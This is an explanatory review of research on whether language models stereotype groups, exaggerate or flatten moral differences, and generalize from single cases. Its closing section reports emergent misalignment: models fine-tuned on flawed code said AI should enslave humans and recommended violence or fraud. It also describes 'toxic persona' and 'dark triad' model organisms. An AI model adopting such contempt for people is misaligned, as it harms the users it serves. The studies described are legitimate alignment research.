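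The firefighter results are better evidence of a double standard, because the model judged the same claim twice. In 61% of these conversations, Claude agreed that a man who had put out a fire was more likely to be a firefighter than a woman who had done so. It then rated how fair and just Person X was for saying this, and the ratings averaged 1.9 across all the conversations. Even if Claude gave the minimum rating whenever it had disagreed with the claim, its ratings when it had agreed averaged at most about 2.4.

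Claude's ratings for accuracy and intelligence were higher, averaging 2.9, and could have been about neutral in the conversations where it agreed. GPT-4o's ratings were similarly split for construction workers. It agreed with Person X in 44% of conversations, and its ratings averaged 4.2 for accuracy and intelligence but 3.0 for fairness and justness. The models may have thought the statement was true but unfair to make. The debate over John Hope Franklin's club shows that these two views are compatible, but it is harder to defend Claude calling Person X unfair for an opinion it had just expressed itself.

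The same split could appear when a model judges a group. A model may calculate correctly that few members of a profession steal and still condemn the profession, if its moral judgment doesn't depend on the calculation. A model could also be too lenient. If it treats any unflattering statistic about a group as unfair, it might reject an accurate report that misconduct is common in a police department. Vitali and Banaji tested neither case, since Person X is an individual and the statistics concerned who holds which job.

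Both models are also old by now. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. The prompts also asked for only numbers in a fixed format. Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that a newer model with time to reason would avoid the mistakes in the pilot estimates. Its ratings of Person X might not change, because better arithmetic doesn't settle whether it is fair to say that a man is more likely to be the doctor.

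## Do models exaggerate how groups differ morally?

Someone who overestimates how much two groups' values differ may condemn one of them over a difference that is mostly imaginary. Language models describe members of American political parties as further apart in their values than they are. But recent models underestimate how much everyday norms vary between countries.

The studies that found exaggeration compare a model's estimates for whole groups with surveys of people in those groups. They measure values and opinions, not how many members do wrong, so they are indirect evidence about models' moral judgments of groups.

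### Distinctive traits and common traits

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea of representativeness into a mathematical model. The model expresses it as a ratio:

Representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

According to the model, people give too much weight to traits that are much more common in a group than elsewhere, even when few members of the group have them. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of red hair. About 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide, so people think of the Irish as red-haired although most are not.

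Bordalo and colleagues describe inaccurate stereotypes as a form of base-rate neglect, and they expect the worst distortions when two groups are similar. Suppose 0.2% of one profession steals and 0.1% of another does. Honesty is almost equally common in both, but theft is twice as common in the first. This makes theft the first profession's most representative trait, although 998 in 1,000 of its members are honest. Compared with a third profession in which 0.4% steal, the same members seem distinctively honest. The choice of comparison group can therefore make a verdict too harsh or too lenient.

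For opinions on a numerical scale, the model predicts what people will believe about a group's average:

Predicted mean = (1 + γ) × true mean − γ × the other group's true mean

The number γ (gamma) measures the exaggeration and is zero for an accurate belief. If the true means are 5 and 4 and γ is 0.5, the predictions are

First group: 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 5.5

Second group: 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5

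The believed gap is 2 points, twice the real one. In general, the believed gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one, so a negative γ shrinks it. If the two true means are equal, the prediction is correct whatever γ is. The formula therefore describes stereotypes with what Bordalo and colleagues call a "kernel of truth", not invented differences.

### Where models place the two parties

Jeoung and colleagues used this formula to compare six language models with people. They mainly used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, on subjects such as abortion, defense spending and health insurance. Thousands of Republicans and Democrats had given their own positions, usually on a scale from 1 to 7, and survey respondents had also guessed where each party stood. The researchers asked each model to make the same guesses 20 times.

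They also used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They had answers to it from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats, but no data on people's guesses about the parties. The table gives the average γ.

| | Political issues | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
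| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| People | 0.44 | no data |

Every model exaggerated more than people did on the political issues, but γ is unreliable when the true gap between the parties is small, because it divides the error by that gap. The gap on women's rights was only 0.27 points, so a modest error there produces a very large γ. Without that question, people's average γ falls from 0.44 to about 0.13, while GPT-3.5's falls only to about 1.5 and GPT-4's rises slightly.

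These figures also cover only the estimates for Republicans. The gap between the two parties uses the estimates for both and doesn't involve dividing by small numbers. Over the ten political questions, the true gap averaged 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 in people's guesses, 2.1 in Llama 2's answers and 3.4 in GPT-3.5's.

Jeoung and colleagues used two questions to test whether distinctive answers pull a model's estimate away from common ones. On the scale from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most common Republican answer and the most distinctive. On defense spending, the most common Republican answer was the midpoint, 4, while the most distinctive was 6, which Republicans gave 2.4 times as often as Democrats. Four models overestimated the Republican average by at most 0.9 points on the first question and by up to 2 points on the second. All four did worse on defense spending, as the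 theory predicts, though two questions is a very small sample.

The benchmark has two problems, however. The models had to say where "the Republican Party" stands, but the researchers compared this with where ordinary Republicans place themselves, and a party's leaders and platform may be more extreme than its voters. The survey answers also come from many years, while a model may describe the parties as they are today. The first problem affects people's guesses equally, but the second could make models look worse than people.

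### People's own moral stereotypes

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, avoided the mismatch between parties and members. They had 2,212 Americans fill in parts of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. Liberals cared more about harm and fairness, and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity. Participants got the direction of these differences right but overestimated their size. The real gap averaged 0.57 points across the five foundations, while the gap participants imagined averaged 1.41. Even extreme liberals and extreme conservatives were only 0.98 points apart.

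Participants rated the typical conservative at 2.46 on a six-point scale of how much harm matters in deciding whether something is wrong, but conservatives' own average was 3.43. An error like this could easily lead people to judge conservatives harshly, because someone who believes conservatives hardly care about harm will read cruelty into their policies.

Liberals exaggerated the most and were the least accurate about both liberals and conservatives. Conservatives also underestimated how much other conservatives care about harm and fairness. Hostility toward another group can't fully explain these errors, just as it can't fully explain why some atheists linked atheism with serial murder.

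An imagined gap 2.5 times the real one corresponds to a γ of about 0.74, if the exaggeration is equal on both sides. Of the six models, only Qwen2.5 had a higher γ for moral foundations. The comparison is rough because the samples and calculations differ, but it gives no reason to think those models exaggerated moral differences more than people do. The evidence that they did worse than people is about political issues.

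*Issue Salience and Political Stereotypes* reports that American voters' exaggerations can be predicted from how common extreme attitudes are in each party, and are larger on issues a voter considers important. People often consider moral issues the most important, so exaggeration may be worst on those issues, where it also does the most damage.

### The same error in newer models

The party study used old models, but newer models still exaggerate. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had them answer as each person would. Simulated and real Republicans faced the same questions, so their answers can be compared directly. The table shows the results for a survey of 622 people about subjects such as climate and taxes. In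 each row, a value of 1 would match the human figure.

| | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The models exaggerated the difference between the parties and understated the variation within each. If the averages of two real parties were one standard deviation apart and opinions followed a bell curve, about 16% of each party's members would be beyond the other party's average. With GPT-6.1-Sol's gap and spread, the averages are about 5.4 standard deviations apart, so practically nobody would be.

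The loss of variety matters because, as Nisbett and colleagues found, people generalize more readily from one case when they think a group's members are alike. If the same is true of models, a model that treats Republicans as nearly identical might take one Republican's misconduct as typical. Bang and colleagues didn't test whether models do this. Unlike the other models, which answered each question separately, GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions for each person at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

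A model's exaggerated picture of a group can still be more accurate than the one people already have. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that chatbots playing a Democrat and a Republican expressed more extreme views on the environment than real partisans held, but the Republican chatbot's views were much closer to those of real Republicans than Democrats' guesses were.

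### Warning the model about stereotypes

People can sometimes correct a mental shortcut once they know they are using it, so Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts on their six models:

- Awareness: a short explanation of the representativeness heuristic before the question.
- Reasons: a request to give reasons for the answer.
- Revision: the model's first answer, the same explanation, and a request for a revised answer.

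They measured the result with a quantity called κ (kappa). It starts with the answer that the model gives disproportionately often for Republicans:

κ = [P(answer | Republican) / P(answer | Democrat), from the model] / true share of Republicans giving that answer

A high κ means the model treats an answer as highly distinctive even though few Republicans give it. In the real survey answers to the political questions, κ averaged 18.

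| | No remedy | Awareness | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 115 | 27 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 | 22 | 22 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 22 | 19 | 41 |
| Gemini Pro | 45 | 27 | 23 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 17 | 9 | 12 |

All three prompts sharply reduced κ in the four models that began with high values. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 began below the real figure and barely changed, except that the explanation prompt raised Llama 3's κ. On the moral questions, the revision prompt usually worked best. It reduced GPT-4's κ from 157 to 18, compared with 23 in the real answers.

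κ partly measures how often a model repeats the same answer, so a lower κ after a one-sentence warning does not show that the warning cures stereotyping. Suppose a model answers 5 for Republicans and 4 for Democrats in all 20 runs, and these are exactly the true averages. Because it never answers 5 for Democrats, the ratio of its 5s for Republicans to its 5s for Democrats would be infinite, but the researchers add one imaginary response to every count, which makes the ratio 21 to 1. If 25% of Republicans really answer 5, κ is 84, about the same as Llama 2's, even though the model has not exaggerated either party's average. Llama 2 gave the same answer every time for 19 of the 20 combinations of party and question. A prompt that only made its answers more varied would reduce κ without bringing its averages closer to the truth.

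Bang and colleagues told models that real people often hold mixed views, gave the simulated people life stories, and made the models' output more random. These changes made opinions on unrelated issues less tightly linked, but mainly by making each simulated person inconsistent. When Qwen's simulated people were asked the same question twice, their answers agreed only 33% to 59% as well as those of real people asked ten days apart. Giving each simulated person a few lasting disagreements with the party line worked better.

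Jeoung and colleagues also looked for an effect of post-training by comparing the chat version of Llama 2 with its pre-trained version. The two versions gave the same answer in 8 of 20 cases. The pre-trained version exaggerated Republican positions less in five cases and Democratic positions less in one, which the researchers take as a sign that post-training may increase exaggeration. But their figures also show that the pre-trained version placed Democrats further left on four of the ten topics, so the evidence is weak.

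### Differences that don't exist

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) found that models can produce a difference between groups that are the same, which the formula with γ can't do.

The researchers used four inkblots and eight abstract artworks, which have no agreed meaning. One set of 300 people wrote down the objects, ideas and feelings that some of the images brought to mind. For each of five pairs of groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, another 300 people predicted what members of each group would write. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did both tasks, first answering as a member of a group and then predicting a group's answers.

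A language model then guessed from the words alone which group each answer belonged to. If the groups' answers are indistinguishable, it should be right about 50% of the time. The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy.

| | People's own answers | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini answering as a member | GPT-4o mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican or Democrat | 49% | 65% | 51% | 90% |
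| Man or woman | 54% | 75% | 51% | 85% |
| Extrovert or introvert | 60% | 77% | 77% | 100% |
| City or country person | 51% | 75% | 56% | 95% |
| Morning or night person | 52% | 78% | 65% | 97% |

Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in the images, but GPT-4o mini predicted that their answers would differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination" and contrast it with people's predictions, which they think only exaggerate real tendencies. But if guesses of party based on real answers are right 49% of the time, there is no visible party difference to exaggerate. The difference people predicted must then be largely invented too, though the invented difference was larger in the models' predictions.

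The study's design may explain some of this. The instructions for the prediction task included a false statement that research had found significant differences between the groups. Each model also answered the same prompt 80 times, and repetitive answers are easier to sort than those of 300 different people. When the Llama model did the guessing, accuracy fell to 84% on GPT-4o mini's party predictions, though it also fell on people's predictions, to 57%.

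The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini a participant's real answers for three images and asked it to predict the fourth. Its predictions for different people were still too similar, but they correctly showed hardly any difference between groups. Information about an individual may therefore keep a model from relying on a group stereotype, even if the model still predicts individuals poorly. Both models are small, and seeing a bat in an inkblot is not a moral matter, so the study shows only that a model can invent group differences when a question presupposes them.

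### Moral values in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), by Aliah Zewail, Jesse Graham and colleagues, tested how accurately models estimate the moral values of whole nations. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), the researchers had survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries on six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then estimated how the average person in each country would answer on the same 1-to-5 scale.

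The models overestimated the moral concerns of some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. The largest errors were for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail and colleagues repeated the test in local languages for nine countries, and with a different theory of morality for 63 countries. The models again underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations.

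This comes closer to a group verdict than anything in the studies of parties, because a nation that seems to care little about right and wrong is easy to condemn. It also contains both errors at once, with flattery for some countries and unfair suspicion of others. But it doesn't follow that the models exaggerated the differences between countries. Suppose a model overestimates a Western country by 0.2 points and underestimates a non-Western one by 0.3:

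| | Western country | Non-Western country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, first case | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Estimate, first case | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Truth, second case | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Estimate, second case | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

The same errors nearly erase the difference in the first case and more than triple it in the second. So an unfair estimate of one group can make two groups look more alike.

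The human figures also have weaknesses. Participants answered online, so they may have been better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. People in some countries may also choose higher numbers on any rating scale, which would look like greater moral concern.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The clearest evidence that models flatten differences between societies comes from Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviors, such as laughing, flirting or reading a newspaper, in ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average ratings.

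All four models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. If two societies' true means are 5 and 4, for example, estimates of 4.75 and 4.25 would halve the gap, which corresponds to a γ of −0.25. Within each society, however, the models' estimates for the 150 combinations of behavior and situation were more spread out than the survey ratings, so the models weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers.

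The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. The correlation between estimated and real differences averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. Asking in local languages helped a little, but none of them got the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia right in either English or Arabic.

Someone who knows little about how societies differ should guess close to the overall average, so some flattening is sensible. Errors are smallest, on average, when the ratio of the estimates' spread to the true spread equals the correlation between the estimates and the real ratings. GPT-5's correlation was 0.27, so its estimates should have varied about 27% as much as the real ratings, but they varied 49% as much. By this rough calculation, a one-point difference between two societies in GPT-5's estimates corresponded to a real difference of only about half a point.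 GPT-5 therefore understated cultural differences overall, but the particular differences it reported were too large given how weakly its estimates correlated with the real ratings.

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), also found that models tend to compress moral differences between cultures. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) had a model make moral judgments in several languages and found that its answers varied but did not preserve the real differences between countries. The answers matched Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries best.

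### When models stretch differences and when they flatten them

A likely reason for the different results is the amount of text about each contrast. Journalists, politicians and voters constantly describe how Republicans differ from Democrats, with an emphasis on the positions that divide them. Few people have written about whether Algerians or Saudis mind more when someone reads a newspaper at a party. A model can therefore draw on a ready-made contrast between the parties, but has to rely on something more general to compare Algerians and Saudis. The age of the models can't explain the different results, since recent models produced both kinds.

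One result in the study of everyday norms fits this explanation. The models identified the pattern of differences best for kissing, flirting and other behavior that people may call vulgar, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write about such differences more openly. But that result concerns which societies are stricter, not how large the differences are. The inkblot results fit less well, because hardly anyone has written about what Republicans see in inkblots. The wording of the inkblot question included the claim that the groups differ, and the models drew the content of their answers from familiar labels such as "Republican" or "introvert".

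Post-training could also contribute if it discourages generalizations about nationalities more than those about parties. People may show a similar pattern. Graham and colleagues discuss an earlier review that found little general exaggeration in stereotypes about race, gender and occupation, and they suggest that people want to appear unprejudiced about such groups but feel free to exaggerate about politics. Giving the same models matched questions about parties and countries, before and after post-training, would help separate these explanations, but no one has done this yet.

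Flattening can also lead to unfair verdicts. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' ratings were closest to their ratings for the United States in three of four cases and second closest in the fourth. A model that assumes roughly American norms everywhere could mistake ordinary conduct in another country for widespread rudeness or indecency. It could also excuse conduct that most people there consider wrong.

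## Do extreme examples change a model's view of a whole group?

No published experiment seems to show a language model one shocking case, such as a crime by a priest, and then measure both its estimate of how common such cases are and its moral judgment of the real group. The closest tests use invented groups. In the largest of them, one member's cheating reduced the pride models expressed in their group but hardly changed how they treated its other members. Training has a stronger effect, as models trained on documents that described chatbot users as exploiters came to express distrust of people in general. But those documents stated the generalization outright, so the models did not have to infer it from a few cases.

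### One cheater in a small group

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) simulated thousands of small societies with fifteen OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and repeated the main tests with three Claude models. In a standard society, eight copies of one model formed two groups of four with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each copy divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave each copy several alternative accounts of the next five rounds. In one, a member of its own group was caught cheating. In a control version, that member was mentioned only in neutral terms.

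Each copy then divided more points, this time with the option of keeping some, and answered questions about its group. The table shows how the cheating affected the OpenAI models.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Points given to the cheater | Fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models |
| Favoritism toward uninvolved members of the group | Changed by less than 1 point in 14 of 15 |
| Stated identification with the group | Fell in 12 of 15 |
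| Stated pride in the group | Fell in all 15 |
| Paying a point to disavow the cheater | 96% to 100% of copies did so in 14 of 15 |

The loss of pride isn't evidence of base-rate neglect. An accountant can be ashamed of a fraud at her firm without thinking her colleagues are dishonest. The division of points is closer to a judgment of the other members. On that measure, the models did not react like Hamill's readers, whose opinion of welfare recipients fell after they read one woman's story.

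It isn't clear, however, that the models were right to leave the other members' share unchanged. One cheater is a quarter of a group of four, so it might be reasonable to trust the rest slightly less. But the points are mostly for generosity, and one member's cheating is weak evidence of how generous the others are. Although the control version shows what the scandal changed, there is no correct answer to compare that change with, so Chen's experiment can't show whether the models updated enough.

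The models' responses also depended on how the rest of the group reacted. When the others publicly condemned the cheater, GPT-4.1 and several other models recovered some of their identification with the group and most of their pride. When the others excused the cheater, identification fell further in most models. A drop makes sense because a cover-up is better evidence about an institution than the original offense. But when the group excused the cheater, the share of copies that paid to disavow the cheater also fell sharply, to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3. These models reported feeling worse about the group but still adopted its excuse, which in a real institution could lead to the lenient error.

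A single good deed had as little effect on how the models treated other group members as a single bad deed. When a member won a prize and shared it, the points given to uninvolved members stayed within 0.15 of the control value in all but the two smallest models. Some of the stronger models could not become more favorable because they already gave their own group every point they gave away, but the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models could have.

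The result was different in another version, where two members of the group persecuted the copy for five rounds while the rest went along with it. In 12 of the 15 models, the points given to members who had not taken part fell sharply. In groups of four, the persecutors are two of the copy's three companions and the third did nothing to stop them, so this looks more like a fair judgment of the group than a hasty one. Identification with the group also turned negative in groups of nine, where the persecutors were only two of eight companions.

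Chen's explanation is that a single act changes one member's reputation, while models learn what a group is like from repeated behavior. In a further experiment that supports this, Chen wrote histories in which the copy's own group kept favoring the other group, and all fifteen models favored the other group too. When one member's record contradicted the group's, the eleven stronger models followed the individual's record and the four smallest followed the group's. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) found in a separate simulation that past hostile acts predicted agents' later bias toward their own group, but past hateful language did not.

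All of this concerns how a model treats its own team in a game. When a user asks about the police, the model doesn't belong to the group and has already been trained on a lot of text about it.

### More examples of one group than of another

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapted Hamilton and Gifford's experiment on illusory correlation. Nine models and about 100 people read 39 statements about animals in a fictional forest, such as a squirrel that shared its nuts and a skunk that stole a berry. As in the original experiment, Group A had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and Group B had 9 and 4. Participants then chose which group they would prefer a teammate from.

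People chose the smaller group 46% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split. The models chose it 15% of the time on average. GPT-3.5 chose it 4% of the time, GPT-4o 5%, GPT-5.2 12% and GPT-5 13%. The open models ranged from 11% for Gemma 2 9B to 32% for Qwen2.5 14B. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average, but it was still 20 percentage points below the human figure.

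The researchers ran three more versions with four of the models. In the first, both groups had the same number of statements and the same proportion of good acts. In the second, Group A was still larger but behaved slightly worse (16 good and 8 bad acts, against 9 and 4). In the third, the groups had the same number of statements, but one behaved clearly worse (7 good and 6 bad acts, against 9 and 4).

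| | Original: chose smaller group | Equal groups: chose formerly smaller group | Larger group slightly worse: chose smaller group | One group clearly worse: chose worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 37% | 22% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 41% | 31% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 48% | 35% | 39% |

Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer in the original version, and conclude that models are more prone to the illusion than people. But preferring the group with more evidence can be reasonable. A reader who starts as if they had already seen five good acts and five bad ones from each group will estimate from these counts that 64% of Group A's acts are good, compared with 61% of Group B's.

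A reader who must pick one group should pick A every time, even if the difference is only three points, so the 5% and 12% don't show that the models judged Group B to be much worse. In the version where the larger group behaved slightly worse, the same starting assumption still puts A ahead, by 62% to 61%. With a starting assumption worth only four acts, B would be narrowly ahead and the models' preference for A would be a mistake. Nobody knows which starting assumption fits the models, so this version doesn't show whether they were wrong.

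The experiment also contains no extreme examples. The worst offenses were things like throwing a stone at a barking dog. The models gave no prevalence estimates or moral verdicts, and the prompt said there was no right or wrong answer. The result does suggest that the number of examples affects a model's preference between groups, even when the proportions are the same. Most acts in this experiment were good, so the group with more coverage benefited. If most acts were bad, as in crime news, the same starting assumption would make the group with more coverage look worse, but Mai and colleagues didn't test that case.

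Models can also create a lopsided sample for themselves. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ. The models still developed biases and assigned tasks less fairly than people did. Newer and larger models did worse. The researchers connect this to the choice between trying new options and repeating ones that have worked, which also produces the hot-stove effect in people. The biases in this study were about who was suited to which task rather than who behaved badly.

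### Individual cases and statistics

No one seems to have tested whether a model's moral judgment of a group follows a vivid anecdote or an accurate statistic when the model is given both. Work on simpler material suggests that models may not share people's tendency to give individual cases too much weight.

In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models estimated a proportion from a record of outcomes, then received new evidence as either a count or a list of individual outcomes. The count had more influence. When the proportion in the new evidence rose by ten percentage points, Qwen3-32B's estimate rose by about 5 points with a count and about 2.5 with a list. The newer Qwen3.8-27B's estimate rose by 8 to 9 points with a count and 2 to 5 with a list. Both forms contain the same information, so at least one had the wrong amount of influence. But a list of outcomes lacks the detail that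 makes a news story memorable, so models may respond differently to news stories.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) used a game in which players see one or more numbers that fit a hidden rule and judge which other numbers fit it. After a single example, people often inferred a general rule, but a GPT model rarely went beyond the number it had seen. With four examples, the model's answers were about as close to those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner as people's were. This is mild evidence against the idea that models generalize from one case to a whole category, although numbers don't carry stereotypes as groups of people do.

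Other experiments found that models put too much weight on weak evidence. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of other people's economic choices that clearly revealed nothing about those people's actual preferences, and both models followed them anyway. Hamill's readers similarly failed to discount a case they knew was atypical, but this experiment concerned money and imitation. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), eight truthful posts about the 2014 shooting in Ferguson, Missouri, led all five agents that read them to accept that the police were running a smear campaign against the dead man.

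### Training on descriptions of people

Unlike a prompt, which affects one conversation, training can change every later answer. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied what a model learns from reading about the people who use AI. They had another model turn 1,625 realistic scenarios, such as a researcher asking a chatbot to survey a field, into matched sets of news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents. The sets had the same tasks and settings and differed only in the users' main motive. In the prosocial set, users mostly wanted to help others. In the antisocial set, the same researcher used the chatbot to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders. In the other two sets, users either pursued legitimate personal goals or just wanted to finish the task.

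The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-32B on more than 12,000 documents of each kind. They then had each copy play a trust game, in which it receives $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may return some of it.

Prosocial models expected more money back than antisocial models did when they had no information about the other player's record. This was true whether the other player was an ordinary person, a user of AI assistants or an AI agent, but the gap was largest for AI users, the group the documents described. The researchers also supplied records of ten earlier exchanges, in which the other player had returned either generous amounts or very little. For comparison, they replaced the other player's decision with a random device that had the same record. The table gives the average amount sent.

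| Recipient and record | Prosocial models | Antisocial models |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI user, generous record | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Person, exploitative record | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, generous record | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Random device, exploitative record | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The antisocial models held back money when a person controlled the return, and the comparison with the device shows that this wasn't just general stinginess or pessimism about money. Two control models were trained on emotional accounts of good and bad luck that was nobody's fault. They did not become similarly suspicious of users, so the emotional tone of the documents can't explain the result either.

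The second row is the most relevant to base rates. For an AI user with a generous record, both kinds of model predicted they would get back about $15 if they sent the full $10. The antisocial models had therefore learned from the record and predicted a profit from sending the money, but they sent only $3.70. A model may thus correctly estimate how one member of a group will behave and still treat that member according to its opinion of the group.

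The prosocial models may have made the opposite mistake. After three exploitative exchanges they sent nothing, but after ten they sent $4.30 to a person who had almost never returned anything. More evidence of exploitation shouldn't increase trust. Some of the money may have been a gift, since it triples for the recipient, but the models seemed less likely to make such a gift after only three exchanges.

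The antisocial models also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests from ordinary users, compared with at most 2% for the other models. When a request was ambiguous, the other models attributed bad intentions more often if the user's earlier requests had been exploitative than if they had been helpful. The earlier requests made no difference to how often the antisocial models did so.

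Part of this change was reasonable, given the documents the models had received. The antisocial documents presented exploitation as most users' main goal, which would justify wariness toward users if it were true. Because chatbot users are a large part of the population, some loss of trust in people generally might also be reasonable. Kumar and colleagues have no measure of how large that loss should be, so the experiment can't show when the generalization went too far. It does show that a false claim about a whole population can affect a model's behavior when it appears in text the model is given.

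The study also doesn't show that a few vivid cases can mislead a model about a population. When antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, the models still endorsed the antisocial description of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% without those documents. But the other 99% was general web text, not accounts of well-behaved users. A test of base-rate neglect in training would mix a few documents about users who behave shockingly with many about ordinary users, and leave the model to infer the proportions.

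The results also vary between models. When the researchers repeated the work with OLMo 3.1 32B, its antisocial version sent less to an unfamiliar person than its prosocial version did ($1.10 against $3.40) but expected slightly more back. Even the antisocial Qwen models sent more to unfamiliar people than Qwen did before this training.

A different experiment came closer to showing that models generalize from one person to others. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on brief reactions to everyday events, all reflecting one belief, such as that one is worthless or incapable. In one version, the reactions belonged to someone called Sam. Training changed the models' judgments about Sam, about themselves and about Jordan, who had never appeared in training, by similar amounts, although one person's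 outlook should be only weak evidence about a stranger's. However, the beliefs weren't moral, and the training used hundreds of reactions rather than a single striking case.

Models can also learn hostility to a group directly. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), models fine-tuned on tweets by American partisans took on the biases in those tweets. The tweets already contained judgments of whole groups, so the models could learn the biases without generalizing from individual cases.

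### Models that turn against humanity

Fine-tuning can lead a model to make extreme claims about humanity even when the fine-tuning data contains nothing about humanity. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on many unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the effect further. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a Qwen model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user was not warned about. When someone then asked for philosophical thoughts about humans and AI, the models answered that AI should enslave humans. They also recommended violence or fraud as ways to make money quickly.

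Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026) reports that the altered GPT-4o gave such misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original model never did. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found the same effect after fine-tuning on each of three datasets, whether or not the model had earlier been trained on more favorable accounts of AI. When asked about women and men, one of its altered models answered that men have a natural advantage and should make most decisions.

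These judgments of whole groups are unjustified, but they don't result from base-rate neglect. Code with security flaws contains no information about how many people are cruel or how capable women are, so the model did not infer from a few bad people that most people are bad. Instead, its character changed, and the new character shows contempt for people and gives bad financial advice.

Later research supports this reading. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training on different narrow datasets shifts a model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. They argue that a generally bad character is easier to learn in training than a bad habit confined to one task. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature associated with a toxic persona that predicts the misbehavior and can be used to control it. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*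 (2026) targets character directly by fine-tuning models on questionnaire items about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

A model that has made a mistaken inference should respond to correction differently from one with a hostile character. Someone who condemns priests because they think half of them are criminals should soften on learning the true figure. A model with a hostile character might state the true figure and still condemn priests. It should also be hostile when it isn't discussing a group.

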